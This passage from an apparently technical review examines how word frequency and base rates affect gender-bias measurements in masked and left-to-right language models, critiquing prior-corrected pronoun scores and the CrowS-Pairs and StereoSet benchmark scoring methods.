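Here A is the negative of the average state just before the dot product, and B is roughly the same for all tokens. They fitted this formula to BERT and report, as a rough result, that it accounted for about 83% of the variation in log-probability across tokens. To test whether the relationship was causal, they edited token vectors along the direction A in three left-to-right models. These edits could raise or lower a token's average probability up to twentyfold with little effect on other tokens.

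The mean log-odds of *he* over *she* exactly equals the average state multiplied by (w_he − w_she), plus the difference in b_last between the two words if the model has that term. A small tilt of the average state towards *he* is enough to produce a masculine default.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction that encodes the unigram distribution in four families of left-to-right models, including Llama and Gemma. They located it by fitting the tokens' output vectors to the logarithms of their corpus frequencies, which requires no test sentences. The fit accounted for 75% to 92% of the variation. They then split each prediction into a part along this direction and a remainder:

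P(word | context) ∝ P(word)^λ × L(word, context)

The exponent λ measures how strongly the frequency direction affects the prediction. This direction contributes nothing at λ = 0 and the full effect of corpus frequency at λ = 1. For the pronouns, the direction adds λ × log(P(he)/P(she)) to the log-odds of "he" over "she".

In passages from Wikipedia, λ started high and fell as the context grew. It jumped when Liu and colleagues spliced in a different article, and stayed high when they shuffled the words. λ was generally lower in larger models. After about 250 tokens, it averaged 0.86 in a Llama model with one billion parameters and 0.17 in one with eight billion. If *he* were three times as common as *she*, the frequency direction would multiply the odds of *he* over *she* by 2.6 in the smaller model and by only 1.2 in the larger.

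These results are compatible with Bayes' rule, in which the base rate has the same weight in every context. L is what remains after Liu and colleagues remove one direction, not the probability of the context given the word, so it may also contain information about frequency. A model with λ = 0.17 can still reproduce the full base rate if L supplies the rest, so a low λ doesn't show that a model has little frequency-driven bias.

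Other studies describe smaller components that move predictions towards or away from corpus frequencies. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies individual neurons with this effect in left-to-right models, and reports that less confident predictions tend to be closer to corpus frequencies. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examines the few dimensions of the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs. In five of eight left-to-right models, these dimensions favoured common tokens. Setting them to zero in Pythia-12b, where they make up 36 of 5,120 dimensions, cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

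Macocco and colleagues found that these dimensions act much like a constant. They push the prediction towards *the* even where another word fits, and the remaining dimensions have to outweigh them. This is compatible with a falling λ, which measures the combined effect of all dimensions. BERT may work differently. Macocco and colleagues note that in an earlier study of BERT, removing extreme dimensions had the opposite effect and made common tokens more likely. They suggest that the type of model or how the dimensions were chosen could explain the difference.

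None of these studies measured a masculine default, but *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides suitable models for doing so. It trained encoders and left-to-right models on the same public data, so the pronouns in that data can be counted. When the models filled in pronouns in sentences from WinoGender, a test about people in various occupations, both types strongly favoured masculine pronouns, though the encoders predicted gender-neutral ones more often than the left-to-right models did. These results do not separate base rates from stereotypes, but one could compute the constant part of each model's log-odds from its average state and output vectors, then compare it with the pronoun counts.

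### Frequency also distorts scores from static word embeddings

Static word embeddings, which are older than masked language models, give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. A common gender-bias score for a word such as *engineer* is its average cosine similarity to a list of female words minus its average similarity to a list of male words. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and colleagues trained two widely used types, GloVe and skip-gram, on English Wikipedia and found that the most frequent words tended to score as male with both.

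Valentini and colleagues tested whether frequent words score as male because they appear in more male contexts. They made five copies of the corpus with all the words shuffled, which kept every word's frequency but destroyed its associations. Frequent words still scored as male, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. This is probably because the vectors encode frequency. The male words on the list are mostly more common than the female ones, so common words end up closer to them. A score based on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

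This distortion is harder to remove than the b_LN term in BERT's log-odds, which is the same for every occupation and so cancels when two are compared. The distortion depends on the frequency of the word being tested, so it can make one occupation look more male than another just because its title is more common.

BERT's token vectors also encode frequency, so they could produce the same distortion in a test based on cosine similarity. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the b_LN direction from these vectors in BERT-base, the average cosine between them fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Comparing the probabilities of *he* and *she* in the same blank avoids this problem, but the result still depends on each word's base rate.

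## Fill-in-the-blank tests with a correction for the base rate

The simplest pronoun test compares the probabilities a model assigns to *he* and *she* in the sentence "___ is a programmer". The resulting log-odds reflects both the base rates of the two pronouns and any association between *programmer* and gender.

### The log probability bias score

Kurita and colleagues proposed a score that removes the base-rate term by comparing the sentence with a version that hides the job as well. It takes four steps:

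1. Hide the pronoun, leaving "___ is a programmer", and record the probability of *he*. This is the target probability.
2. Hide the job too, leaving "___ is a ___", and record the probability of *he* in the first blank. This is the prior.
3. Divide the target probability by the prior and take the logarithm. A positive result means that the word *programmer* makes *he* more likely.
4. Do the same for *she*, and subtract the result from the one for *he*.

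As a formula, the score is

score(job) = log ( P(he | job) / P(he | job hidden) ) − log ( P(she | job) / P(she | job hidden) )

and putting the two pronouns together gives

score(job) = log ( P(he | job) / P(she | job) ) − log ( P(he | job hidden) / P(she | job hidden) )

The first part is the ordinary log-odds, which equals the base-rate term plus the association. The second part is the model's estimate of the base-rate term. If the estimate is right, the two base-rate terms cancel and only the association remains. If it is too high by an amount e, then

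score(job) = association(job) − e

The error e is the same for every job in the same sentence frame. In the earlier worked example, *he* is three times as common as *she*, and the correct scores are −1.79 for *nurse*, 0 for *arrived* and 0.69 for *engineer*. If the model's prior gave a ratio of 2 instead of 3, all three scores would rise by 0.41. The neutral sentence with *arrived* would then look male, but the difference between *nurse* and *engineer* would still be 2.48. The correction is therefore needed to claim that a job leans male or female, but not to compare two jobs.

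### Results on BERT

Kurita and colleagues first applied the score to five associations that psychologists had found in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. All five were significant in BERT at the 1% level. In the three that concern gender, male words went with career more than family, with mathematics more than the arts, and with science more than the arts. Of the other two, one concerns flowers and insects and the other concerns race. An older test, based on the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors, found none of the five significant.

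The gender results have effect sizes of 1.13, 0.85 and 0.96. Each is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, such as career words and family words, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If every word is a single token, both groups have the same prior, so it cancels out and the uncorrected log-odds would have given the same effect sizes. The frequency of *he* and *she* therefore cannot produce these three results, which makes them good evidence of stereotype-driven bias.

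Another set of results, the share of words with a score above zero, does depend on the prior. A score above zero means that a word is more strongly associated with *he* than with *she*.

| List | Entries | Share leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-paid job titles | 1,000 | 88.5% |
| Technology skills | 17,649 | 84.0% |
| Positive traits | 234 | 80.0% |
| Negative traits | 292 | 78.9% |

Kurita and colleagues took the job titles from the salary records of Montgomery County, Maryland. They sorted 6,882 records by pay and kept the top 1,000, so the list probably leaned male from the start. The list of technology skills may have leaned male too. It is harder to see why a list of personality traits should lean male, and harder still to see why good and bad traits should do so equally.

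### Why good and bad traits both lean male

The shares for positive and negative traits differ by 1.1 percentage points, which is well within chance for lists of this length (the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points). The skew towards *he* seems to have little to do with whether a trait is positive or negative.

A poor prior could explain the lean toward *he*. If BERT underestimates the ratio of *he* to *she* in "___ is ___", which is unlike most of its training input, every trait's score will be too high. The inconsistencies that Young and colleagues found in RoBERTa make a sizeable error plausible. If the trait scores follow a bell curve and 80% of them are above zero, their mean is 0.84 standard deviations above zero, and an error of that size would account for the whole lean. Kurita and colleagues report the shares but not the spread of the scores, so the required error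 in log-odds is unknown.

Alternatively, the prior may be accurate and a masculine default may remain after the correction. If writers often use a generic *he* when describing a type of person, *he* has a real association with personal descriptions in general. The correction would rightly leave this association in place, although it isn't a stereotype about any particular trait. The associations don't have to balance out across these 526 adjectives, because words such as *pregnant* and *here* can also fill the second blank.

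A check that uses only BERT itself would help to decide between the two. In a consistent model, the prior is an average of the predictions with one blank:

P(he | both hidden) = Σ_w P(w | both hidden) × P(he | w)

Here w runs over every word that could fill the second blank. The one-blank predictions on the right are closer to what BERT learned in training. If the right side gave a higher ratio of *he* to *she* than the left, the prior would be too low and the corrected scores too male. The check is imperfect because its weights still come from the sentence with two blanks.

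### Jobs chosen by workforce statistics

Choosing better words also helps. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) applied the same correction in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* to 60 jobs from US labour statistics: 20 with almost no women, 20 near parity and 20 with at least 88% women. They put each job into five sentence frames with 18 words for people, such as *son* and *mother*, and repeated the test in German. The table gives the average log ratios of target to prior, and the difference between them.

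| Language | Jobs | Male words | Female words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Mostly men | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.99 |
| English | Balanced | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| English | Mostly women | −0.68 | 0.50 | −1.18 |
| German | Mostly men | 1.46 | 2.14 | −0.68 |
| German | Balanced | 1.36 | 2.14 | −0.78 |
| German | Mostly women | 1.34 | 2.05 | −0.71 |

The three English differences average 0.07, so this list has almost no overall male lean. This suggests that the 88.5% figure for job titles is due in large part to the choice of highly paid jobs. It doesn't settle the question of the traits, because the sentence frames and most of the gendered words were different.

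Stereotype-driven bias is large. The English score changes by 2.17 between the mostly female and the mostly male jobs, which multiplies the odds by nearly nine. An error in the prior could explain why the balanced jobs lean male by 0.40, but not why they lie much closer to the male group (0.59 away) than to the female group (1.58 away), because it would shift all three groups equally. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the default worker is male unless women typically do the job.

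They also observe that the scores of male words vary less than those of female words, and suggest that male words have a more stable position in BERT. Base rates alone could produce some of this. Suppose that *he* and *she* are the only candidates for a blank, and the context raises the odds of *he* from 3:1 to 6:1. The probability of *he* rises from 75% to 86%, which increases its logarithm by 0.13, while the probability of *she* falls from 25% to 14%, which decreases its logarithm by 0.56. The same change in the odds moves the more common word's score less. Subtracting one score from the other removes this effect, which is a reason not to interpret either score alone.

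### Where the correction fails

The corrected scores show no stereotyping in German. The difference between male and female words is nearly the same for all three groups of jobs, and the mostly male and mostly female jobs differ by only 0.03. The cause is probably grammatical. Feminine job titles usually end in *-in*, so showing the title also reveals the person's gender, and both male and female words become much more likely. The algebra behind the correction also no longer holds, because it assumes the visible words are the same for both genders.

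Long job titles cause a smaller problem. Bartl and colleagues replaced each word of a title with its own blank, so *medical records technician* became three blanks. The number of blanks is a clue to the job, and titles of different lengths have different priors. The error e therefore varies by job, which can distort comparisons between jobs.

Rare words are a bigger obstacle. BehnamGhader and Milios (2022), in *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, tried dividing by a two-blank prior in English, Greek and Persian models and report that it "performed extremely poorly". The models could not estimate very low probabilities accurately, and dividing by a tiny prior produces a huge score. Estimating a prior as one in ten million instead of one in a million is a negligible absolute error, but it raises the log score by 2.3. In English, Sri Lankans, New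 Zealanders and Swedes came out among the five groups most strongly associated with being prejudiced, probably more because these words are rare than because of stereotypes. BehnamGhader and Milios switched to scoring whole sentences. The problem is much smaller for *he* and *she*, which are common words.

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, had the same difficulty replicating Kurita and colleagues' results. Some probabilities were too small for the computer's number format to represent, which left the score undefined. Their results also changed with the word lists. The effect size for career and family was 1.12 in the original study, but in the replication it was 0.54 and not significant with the shortened lists, and 1.00 with the full lists. The effect size in an added test of occupations varied much less, between 0.92 and 0.99 for all three versions of the lists. Because the prior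 largely drops out of these comparisons, the instability comes mainly from the choice of words, and results from lists of fewer than eight words depend a lot on chance.

A corrected score can also reflect a real difference between men and women rather than a stereotype. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, point out that many diseases affect men and women at different rates, so a medical model with no unwanted bias should still give some scores different from zero. They further trained SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, on notes from a Boston hospital and compared its scores with the share of men among patients with each condition. The largest difference in favour of male words was 1.86, for HIV, and 64.6% of the patients with HIV were men.

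Hypertension is more puzzling. It is about equally common in men and women in the general population, while 55.8% of the hospital's hypertension patients were men. Zhang and colleagues treat the model's male-leaning score of 0.84 as an unwanted association learned from the notes. But about 56% of the adult patients in their largest sample were men, so hypertension patients were no more likely to be male than other patients. The surplus of men therefore reflects the base rate, and a successful correction should have brought the score close to zero.

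Male words also scored 0.35 higher for mental illness, although most of those patients were women. The model favoured male words for seven of the eight topics. As with good and bad traits, this lean appears almost regardless of the subject, which suggests a poor estimate of the prior. The lean could also come from the calculation, since the paper's pseudocode leaves the medical condition visible when it computes the prior. This may be only a misprint, but if the code did the same, the score differs from the one Kurita and colleagues defined.

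### Control prompts

An evaluator can also measure the baseline with sentences on a related topic instead of hiding a second word. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) hid the subject in sentences such as "___ has depression" and "___ takes medication for anxiety". They used 11 mental illnesses and, for comparison, 11 other conditions, including diabetes and pneumonia. They added up the probabilities of male and female pronouns, nouns and first names, leaving out any word with a probability below 1%.

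In the sentences about mental illness, RoBERTa gave female subjects 32% of the probability and male subjects 19%. This gap of 13 percentage points was mostly specific to mental health, since the gap in the control sentences was only 4 points. The gap was widest in sentences about getting treatment, at 34% to 19%, which fits the stereotype that men don't seek help.

RoBERTa favoured female subjects even though it was trained mainly on web text, where Tan and Celis counted more masculine than feminine pronouns. The context must therefore have outweighed any masculine default due to word frequency.

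The controls were just as informative for ClinicalLongformer, a model trained on medical notes. It favoured male subjects by 14% to 10% in the sentences about mental illness and by 14% to 9% in the control sentences. The model therefore favoured male subjects in medical sentences generally, and if anything mental illness moved it slightly towards female ones. Without the controls, the first result might have looked like an association between mental illness and men.

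Control sentences avoid the unnatural input with two blanks, but they have associations of their own. Heart disease and Alzheimer's disease are not neutral topics, and RoBERTa's 4-point gap in favour of women may reflect health topics in general. The comparison therefore isolates only the effect of mental illness relative to other illness. Gaps in percentage points are also hard to compare between models, a problem the log-odds would not have. In MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained further on mental-health posts from Reddit, the gap was only 5 points. But it also put 24% of its probability on words without a gender, such as *OP* (the "original poster" of a thread), against 7% in RoBERTa, which leaves less to divide between men and women.

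### Newer encoders and diffusion models

Most pronoun tests still use models from 2018 and 2019. These models remain popular, and BERT-base had 90 million downloads in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq*. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT on sentences about professions. On their scale, where higher means more biased, BERT-base scored 1.27 for *he* and *she* but 2.51 for *his* and *her*, so a result for one pair of pronouns may not hold for another.

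Nobody appears to have published a pronoun test of ModernBERT. The nearest substitute is the test in *Seq vs Seq* of Ettin, a family of models that follows ModernBERT's recipe with public training data. Ettin's encoders leaned toward masculine pronouns in WinoGender sentences. The test used equal numbers of stereotypically male and female cases, so a surplus of male jobs cannot explain the lean. The encoders range from 17 million to one billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to choose feminine pronouns more often, though the trend was irregular. The test did not correct for base rates, so word frequency may account for some of the lean.

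Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, asked two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, for short stories about people in 60 occupations. Before each model had filled any blanks, they measured its probabilities for masculine and feminine pronouns at the position where the first such pronoun was most likely to appear. They compared these probabilities with the share of women in 120 stories per prompt, generated by a slow method that samples faithfully from the model. The rank correlation was 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

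This matters for prior correction, because a prior also comes from text with most of the informative words hidden. Diffusion models are trained on more text of this kind, so a base rate measured from nearly empty text may be more reliable in LLaDA than in BERT. Che and colleagues did not subtract a base rate, but a prompt about a *person* instead of a manager or a nurse could provide one.

The predictions followed stereotypes. Their rank correlations with the share of women in each occupation in the United States were 0.80 and 0.76. They sometimes favoured women. LLaDA gave a 66% probability that the manager in a story would be a woman, yet only 21% of the managers in the stories it wrote with its default settings were women.

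Part of the difference between predictions and stories comes from how LLaDA chooses which blanks to fill. At each step it proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability, so a less probable pronoun is kept less often. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely gender by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% share into 22%. This alone cannot explain the result for managers, since *she* began as the more likely pronoun. Also, when LLaDA first filled the blanks it was most confident about, the early words made a male character more likely before any pronoun appeared. Among occupations that began close to parity, the share of men was 55% when LLaDA filled one blank per step and 80% when it filled four.

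Word frequency cannot explain that rise, because the model and its training text were the same in both cases. Someone who counted men and women in generated stories would attribute the rise to the model. The rise would not affect a test that measures pronoun probabilities before generation starts.

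## Paired-sentence benchmarks and the original finding

Kaneko and Bollegala first argued, using pairs of sentences, that masked language models (MLMs) absorb differences in word frequency. Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022) state the finding more fully in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, where they use it to justify a multilingual bias score. They write that the earlier work showed frequency differences to be "encoded into MLMs", and that a model "biased towards the male gender" gives higher likelihoods, on average, to sentences with masculine words in both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical contexts.

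The wording presupposes that the model already favours men, and states that this preference does not depend on the context. It does not specify how many masked models have this preference or how much of it comes from word frequency. The main evidence is an experiment in which Kaneko and Bollegala hid every word of the test sentences. Interpreting it requires some understanding of how the benchmarks work.

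### Two benchmarks

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sentences with a blank and three words to fill it. One example is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with *soft* as the stereotype, *determined* as the anti-stereotype and *fish* as a nonsensical option that tests the model's language ability. Only the word describing the girls changes, and every version contains both *girls* and *boys*, so the benchmark's gender category does not compare masculine words with feminine ones.

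*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) does make that comparison. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then changed only the words that identify the group. The dataset has 1,508 pairs, 262 of them about gender. In 1,290 pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group expresses a stereotype, as in "Women are always too sensitive about things", paired with the same sentence about men. In the other 218, that sentence violates a stereotype, as in "She addressed the shareholders as the CEO of the company", paired with the same sentence using *He*.

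Both benchmarks report the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher score. A result of 50% means no overall preference. In CrowS-Pairs, the more stereotypical sentence is about women in the sensitivity example and about a man in the CEO example. A model that simply preferred masculine words would therefore get a result below 50% on the stereotype pairs and above 50% on the anti-stereotype pairs.

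### Four ways to score a sentence

Kaneko and Bollegala explain the scores with this pair:

- *John completed his PhD in machine learning*
- *Mary completed her PhD in machine learning*

The modified words M are *John* and *his* in one sentence and *Mary* and *her* in the other. The unmodified words U are *completed, PhD, in, machine,* and *learning*. S is the whole sentence, and |M| and |S| are the numbers of tokens in M and S.

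StereoSet score = (1/|M|) × sum over w in M of log P(w | U)

CrowS-Pairs score = sum over w in U of log P(w | the rest of U, M)

AUL = (1/|S|) × sum over w in S of log P(w | S)

AULA = (1/|S|) × sum over w in S of a(w) × log P(w | S)

For a sentence about John, the StereoSet score is the probability that the model assigns to *John* and *his* in the blanks of "___ completed ___ PhD in machine learning". By Bayes' rule, this probability depends partly on the words' base rates. If *John* is more common than *Mary* in the training text, the sentence about John has an advantage unrelated to doctorates.

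Nangia and colleagues designed the CrowS-Pairs score to avoid this. It leaves *John* and *his* visible and hides the other words one at a time. In a model that matches its training text exactly, the base rate cancels from every term:

P(completed | other words) = P(whole sentence) / P(sentence with *completed* left blank)

If texts about John became twice as common but kept the same wording, the numerator and the denominator would both double, so their ratio would stay the same. Only the association between the name and the other words affects the result. Frequency could still matter indirectly, because a model may learn little about a very rare word. Nangia and colleagues acknowledge this risk for unusual names, though they expect the model to build on familiar word pieces. Rarity should hardly matter for *he* and *she*, which occur millions of times.

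Kaneko and Bollegala object that hiding a word removes information and changes the context from one prediction to the next. Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), gives the model the complete sentence and has it predict every word, including the modified ones. AULA also multiplies each word's term by a(w), the average attention the model gives that word, so that articles and prepositions count for less.

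### Hiding every word

To study the effect of frequency, Kaneko and Bollegala masked every token in the CrowS-Pairs sentences and scored the original words. They compared the results with those from AUL and AULA, dividing the pairs by whether they were biased towards the advantaged or the disadvantaged group. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 218 and 1,290, so the two groups of pairs are the anti-stereotype and stereotype pairs. Each cell gives the anti-stereotype result first.

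| Model | All words masked | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.13 / 47.36 | 49.54 / 53.49 | 50.46 / 54.65 |
| RoBERTa | 65.14 / 37.05 | 51.38 / 64.26 | 51.83 / 60.78 |
| ALBERT | 55.05 / 45.35 | 55.05 / 52.95 | 54.13 / 52.87 |

With every word masked, all three models favoured the sentence about the advantaged group in more than half of both the anti-stereotype and the stereotype pairs, which is the pattern a preference for common words would produce. RoBERTa did so in 65.1% of the anti-stereotype pairs and 62.9% of the stereotype pairs, BERT in 54.1% and 52.6%, and ALBERT in 55.0% and 54.7%.

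The preference is thus nearly the same in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical contexts, as reported in the 2022 paper. This was almost inevitable, because the models' input was a row of masks with no context words, so their predictions depended only on the length of the sentence. When both sentences have the same number of tokens, the unmodified words get identical probabilities in each and cancel, which leaves only the modified words. For *he* and *she*, the test is an extreme form of Kurita and colleagues' two-blank prior.

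The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models prefer words that name advantaged groups, but it doesn't show how that preference affects their scores in real contexts. The preference also varies in strength between models. Over all 1,508 pairs, RoBERTa gave the advantaged group's sentence the higher score 63.3% of the time, ALBERT 54.7% and BERT 52.9%. The standard error is 1.3 points, so BERT's result is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected with no preference.

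The experiment also does not isolate gender, because it pools nine types of bias. Gender accounts for 17% of the pairs and race for 34%. Much of the preference could come from names, since *James* is far more common than *Jamal*. Names also split into different numbers of tokens, which gives the two sentences different lengths and adds terms to one of the sums. The paper does not report this test's results for the 262 gender pairs alone, which would show whether these models favour masculine words when they see no context.

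### Does the CrowS-Pairs score favour common words?

Kaneko and Bollegala take the all-masked result as evidence that word frequency distorts the CrowS-Pairs score. They argue that frequency raises the score for advantaged groups and leads to an underestimate of bias against disadvantaged ones. But the all-masked test compares only the modified words, and the CrowS-Pairs score doesn't include predictions of those words.

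Nangia and colleagues had already published results that test the inference, because they reported the CrowS-Pairs score separately for the two sets of pairs.

| Model | Anti-stereotype pairs | Stereotype pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa | 51.4 | 66.3 |
| ALBERT | 63.3 | 67.7 |

With the CrowS-Pairs score, the stereotype pairs score higher than the other pairs in all three models, the reverse of the pattern when everything is masked. The comparison is most direct for RoBERTa, because both papers used its large version. Its stereotype pairs scored 37.1 with everything masked and 66.3 with the CrowS-Pairs score, while the other pairs scored 65.1 and 51.4. Frequency may still influence the CrowS-Pairs score, but if so, something else outweighs it.

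These figures also change how the AUL results look. Kaneko and Bollegala report the gap between the two sets as an absolute value. For RoBERTa it falls from 28.09 with every word masked to 12.88 with AUL and 8.95 with AULA, which they present as greater robustness to word frequency. But the AUL and AULA gaps run in the opposite direction from the all-masked gap. They should also be compared with the CrowS-Pairs gap of 14.9, since AUL is meant to replace the CrowS-Pairs score. By that comparison, AUL is only slightly better and AULA moderately better.

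Frequency also fails to explain why the CrowS-Pairs score shows more bias overall than AUL or AULA. RoBERTa scored 65.45 on the CrowS-Pairs score, 62.40 on AUL and 59.48 on AULA. BERT scored 58.62, 52.92 and 54.05. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the CrowS-Pairs score overestimates bias. But six in seven of the pairs are stereotype pairs, where a preference for advantaged groups' words lowers the score. RoBERTa's overall score was 41.1 when its input contained only masks. If frequency affected the CrowS-Pairs score, it would therefore make the total too low.

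Kaneko and Bollegala also give a BERT example in which one sentence says that immigrants "are only good at positions without a lot of human interaction" and the other says the same of Americans. The CrowS-Pairs score is −33.84 for *Immigrants* and −31.72 for *Americans*, so BERT appears to prefer the anti-stereotype. The AULA scores are −0.01 and −0.03, which reverses the order. They attribute the CrowS-Pairs result to frequency, because *Americans* occurs 116,064 times in their corpus and *Immigrants* 53,054 times.

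This explanation is doubtful because the CrowS-Pairs score is based on BERT's predictions of words such as *are only good at positions*, not of *Americans*. Even a full base-rate effect would be too small, since the frequency ratio of 2.2 corresponds to 0.78 on the log scale and the scores differ by 2.12. BERT may have learned more about the more common word, or the phrase *Americans are only* may appear more often in its training text. One example is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

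### The gender results

An early version of the paper gives separate results for gender. The StereoSet figures come from 255 pairs in its public development set.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | BERT | 57.63 | 53.05 | 53.82 |
| CrowS-Pairs | RoBERTa | 58.40 | 58.02 | 59.54 |
| CrowS-Pairs | ALBERT | 56.11 | 48.47 | 46.95 |
| StereoSet | BERT | 63.14 | 49.80 | 48.63 |
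| StereoSet | RoBERTa | 73.33 | 62.75 | 54.12 |
| StereoSet | ALBERT | 63.53 | 64.31 | 62.35 |

With about 260 pairs, the standard error is roughly 3 points. On CrowS-Pairs, RoBERTa prefers the stereotypical sentence on all three scores. The AUL and AULA results for BERT and ALBERT are compatible with no preference, so whether these two models look biased depends on the score used.

None of these figures measures a masculine default. A preference for *he* would raise the result on pairs like the one about the CEO and lower it on pairs like the one about sensitivity, so a single percentage for all the gender pairs mixes the two effects. In the StereoSet rows, the words that differ are ones like *soft* and *determined*, so RoBERTa's fall from 73.33 to 54.12 cannot come from any difference between *he* and *she*.

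### Predicting words the model can see

In AUL, a model predicts words that it can already see. If it copied its input perfectly, it would predict every word with certainty and give both sentences the same score. Kaneko and Bollegala argue that the models do not copy perfectly, because they compress the sentence before making predictions. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's top choice matched the visible token 82.76% of the time, and RoBERTa's matched it 99.54% of the time.

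They also tested whether these predictions depend on meaning. When they shuffled the words of each CrowS-Pairs sentence, accuracy fell to 69.63% for BERT, 80.82% for RoBERTa and 80.86% for ALBERT. Shuffling does not change which words appear, so word frequency could not have caused the fall. In StereoSet, replacing the fitting word with an unrelated one such as *fish* reduced accuracy by 20 points for BERT but only 5 for RoBERTa and ALBERT.

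The shuffling test rules out pure copying. But it is much weaker evidence that AUL detects stereotypes, because shuffling destroys a sentence's grammar, whereas changing *he* to *she* leaves it intact.

BERT's training gives a better reason to think that AUL measures something real. It leaves as many of the chosen tokens unchanged as it replaces with random ones, so BERT has to judge whether a visible token belongs where it stands. If the random tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of V entries, the ideal prediction for a visible word w is approximately

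P(w is the original | w is visible, context) = P(w | context) / ( P(w | context) + 1/V )

On the right, P(w | context) is the ordinary probability of the word when it is hidden. If *he* has a probability of 0.006 in some blank and *she* has 0.002, then with a vocabulary of 30,000, their probabilities when the words are visible are 0.994 and 0.984. The difference in log-probability shrinks from 1.10 to 0.011, but *he* still has the higher probability.

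In this ideal case, AUL reduces the advantage of a common word without removing it. The unmodified words' contributions to the score also shrink, and the most predictable words' contributions shrink the most, so the words that fit the sentence worst have the greatest influence on the total. Since the benchmark counts only which sentence scores higher, even a tiny advantage for *he* can decide a pair in which the other words are evenly matched. BERT, with an accuracy of 83%, falls well short of the ideal, so the formula is only a rough guide. It also does not justify using AUL on a model trained to predict only masked positions.

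The published version of Kaneko and Bollegala's paper adds a comparison with human judgement. Six people had judged each CrowS-Pairs example, and Kaneko and Bollegala tested how well each score identified the pairs that more than three of the six considered biased. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AULA reached 0.71 for BERT, AUL 0.68, the CrowS-Pairs score 0.57 and the StereoSet score 0.45. This supports AULA only indirectly, because people judged whether the sentences express a bias, not whether BERT has learned it.

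### Control sentences

In *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) tested both benchmarks by adding sentences in which the stereotype should not apply. For StereoSet, they swapped the gender, so that a sentence about lazy or diligent women became one about men. RoBERTa-base scored the stereotypical word higher in 71% of the original gender sentences and in 64% of the swapped ones. Scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.95.

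Word frequency is part of the reason. The StereoSet scores correlated at 0.41 with the relative frequency of the two words in Google Books, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in the scores. RoBERTa may prefer *lazy* to *diligent* for anybody because *lazy* is more common. Kaneko and Bollegala describe the same effect, but here it concerns words for traits, not masculine and feminine words.

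Pikuliak and colleagues propose subtracting the score for the swapped sentence:

f = log ( P(weak | women) / P(strong | women) ) − log ( P(weak | men) / P(strong | men) )

The base rates of *weak* and *strong* cancel because they appear in both parts, and those of *women* and *men* do not affect f because the model does not predict these words. On StereoSet's gender sentences, f averaged 0.18, with a margin of error of 0.065. This means the stereotypical word's odds are about 1.2 times as high with the stereotyped gender as with the other. This is reasonable evidence of stereotype-driven bias, though far weaker than the original 71% implies.

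For CrowS-Pairs, Pikuliak and colleagues changed the attribute instead, so that *Women/Men are weak* became *Women/Men are strong*. The scores of the two versions had correlations of between 0.52 and 0.89 across the datasets, although the versions should give opposite results if the score reflected only the stereotype. Some of the shared words may have their own link with gender. For example, Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that a model could associate *always* with men. On the StereoSet sentences, scoring only the attribute cut the correlation from 0.52 to 0.14.

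These controls are another check on whether the CrowS-Pairs score strongly favours masculine sentences. If it did, the sentence about men would tend to score higher with both attributes, and both averages would be negative. On the CrowS-Pairs gender examples, the average was 0.26 for the original pairs and 0.03 for the pairs with the opposite attribute. Both margins of error are about 0.4, so a small masculine preference is possible, but there is no sign of a large one.

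### Counting wins

All of these benchmarks count a small difference in score the same as a large one. On the original CrowS-Pairs gender data, Pikuliak and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.045 in log-likelihood, which was not significant (p = 0.28). Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan found a similar result for RoBERTa-large in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025). The model scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 58.78% of the gender pairs, but the average difference was only 0.11, the smallest among the nine types of bias. They found no significant difference for any type and concluded that the model shows no bias on this benchmark.

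That conclusion goes too far because their statistical model groups sentences by length but does not match each sentence with its partner, so the large differences between unrelated sentences can hide the small ones within pairs. For religion, RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical sentence in 77 of 105 pairs. If the pairs are independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a million. A split as uneven as the one for gender would occur by chance about once in 200 times. Shrestha and colleagues are right that the gender effect is small, but they have not shown that it is absent.

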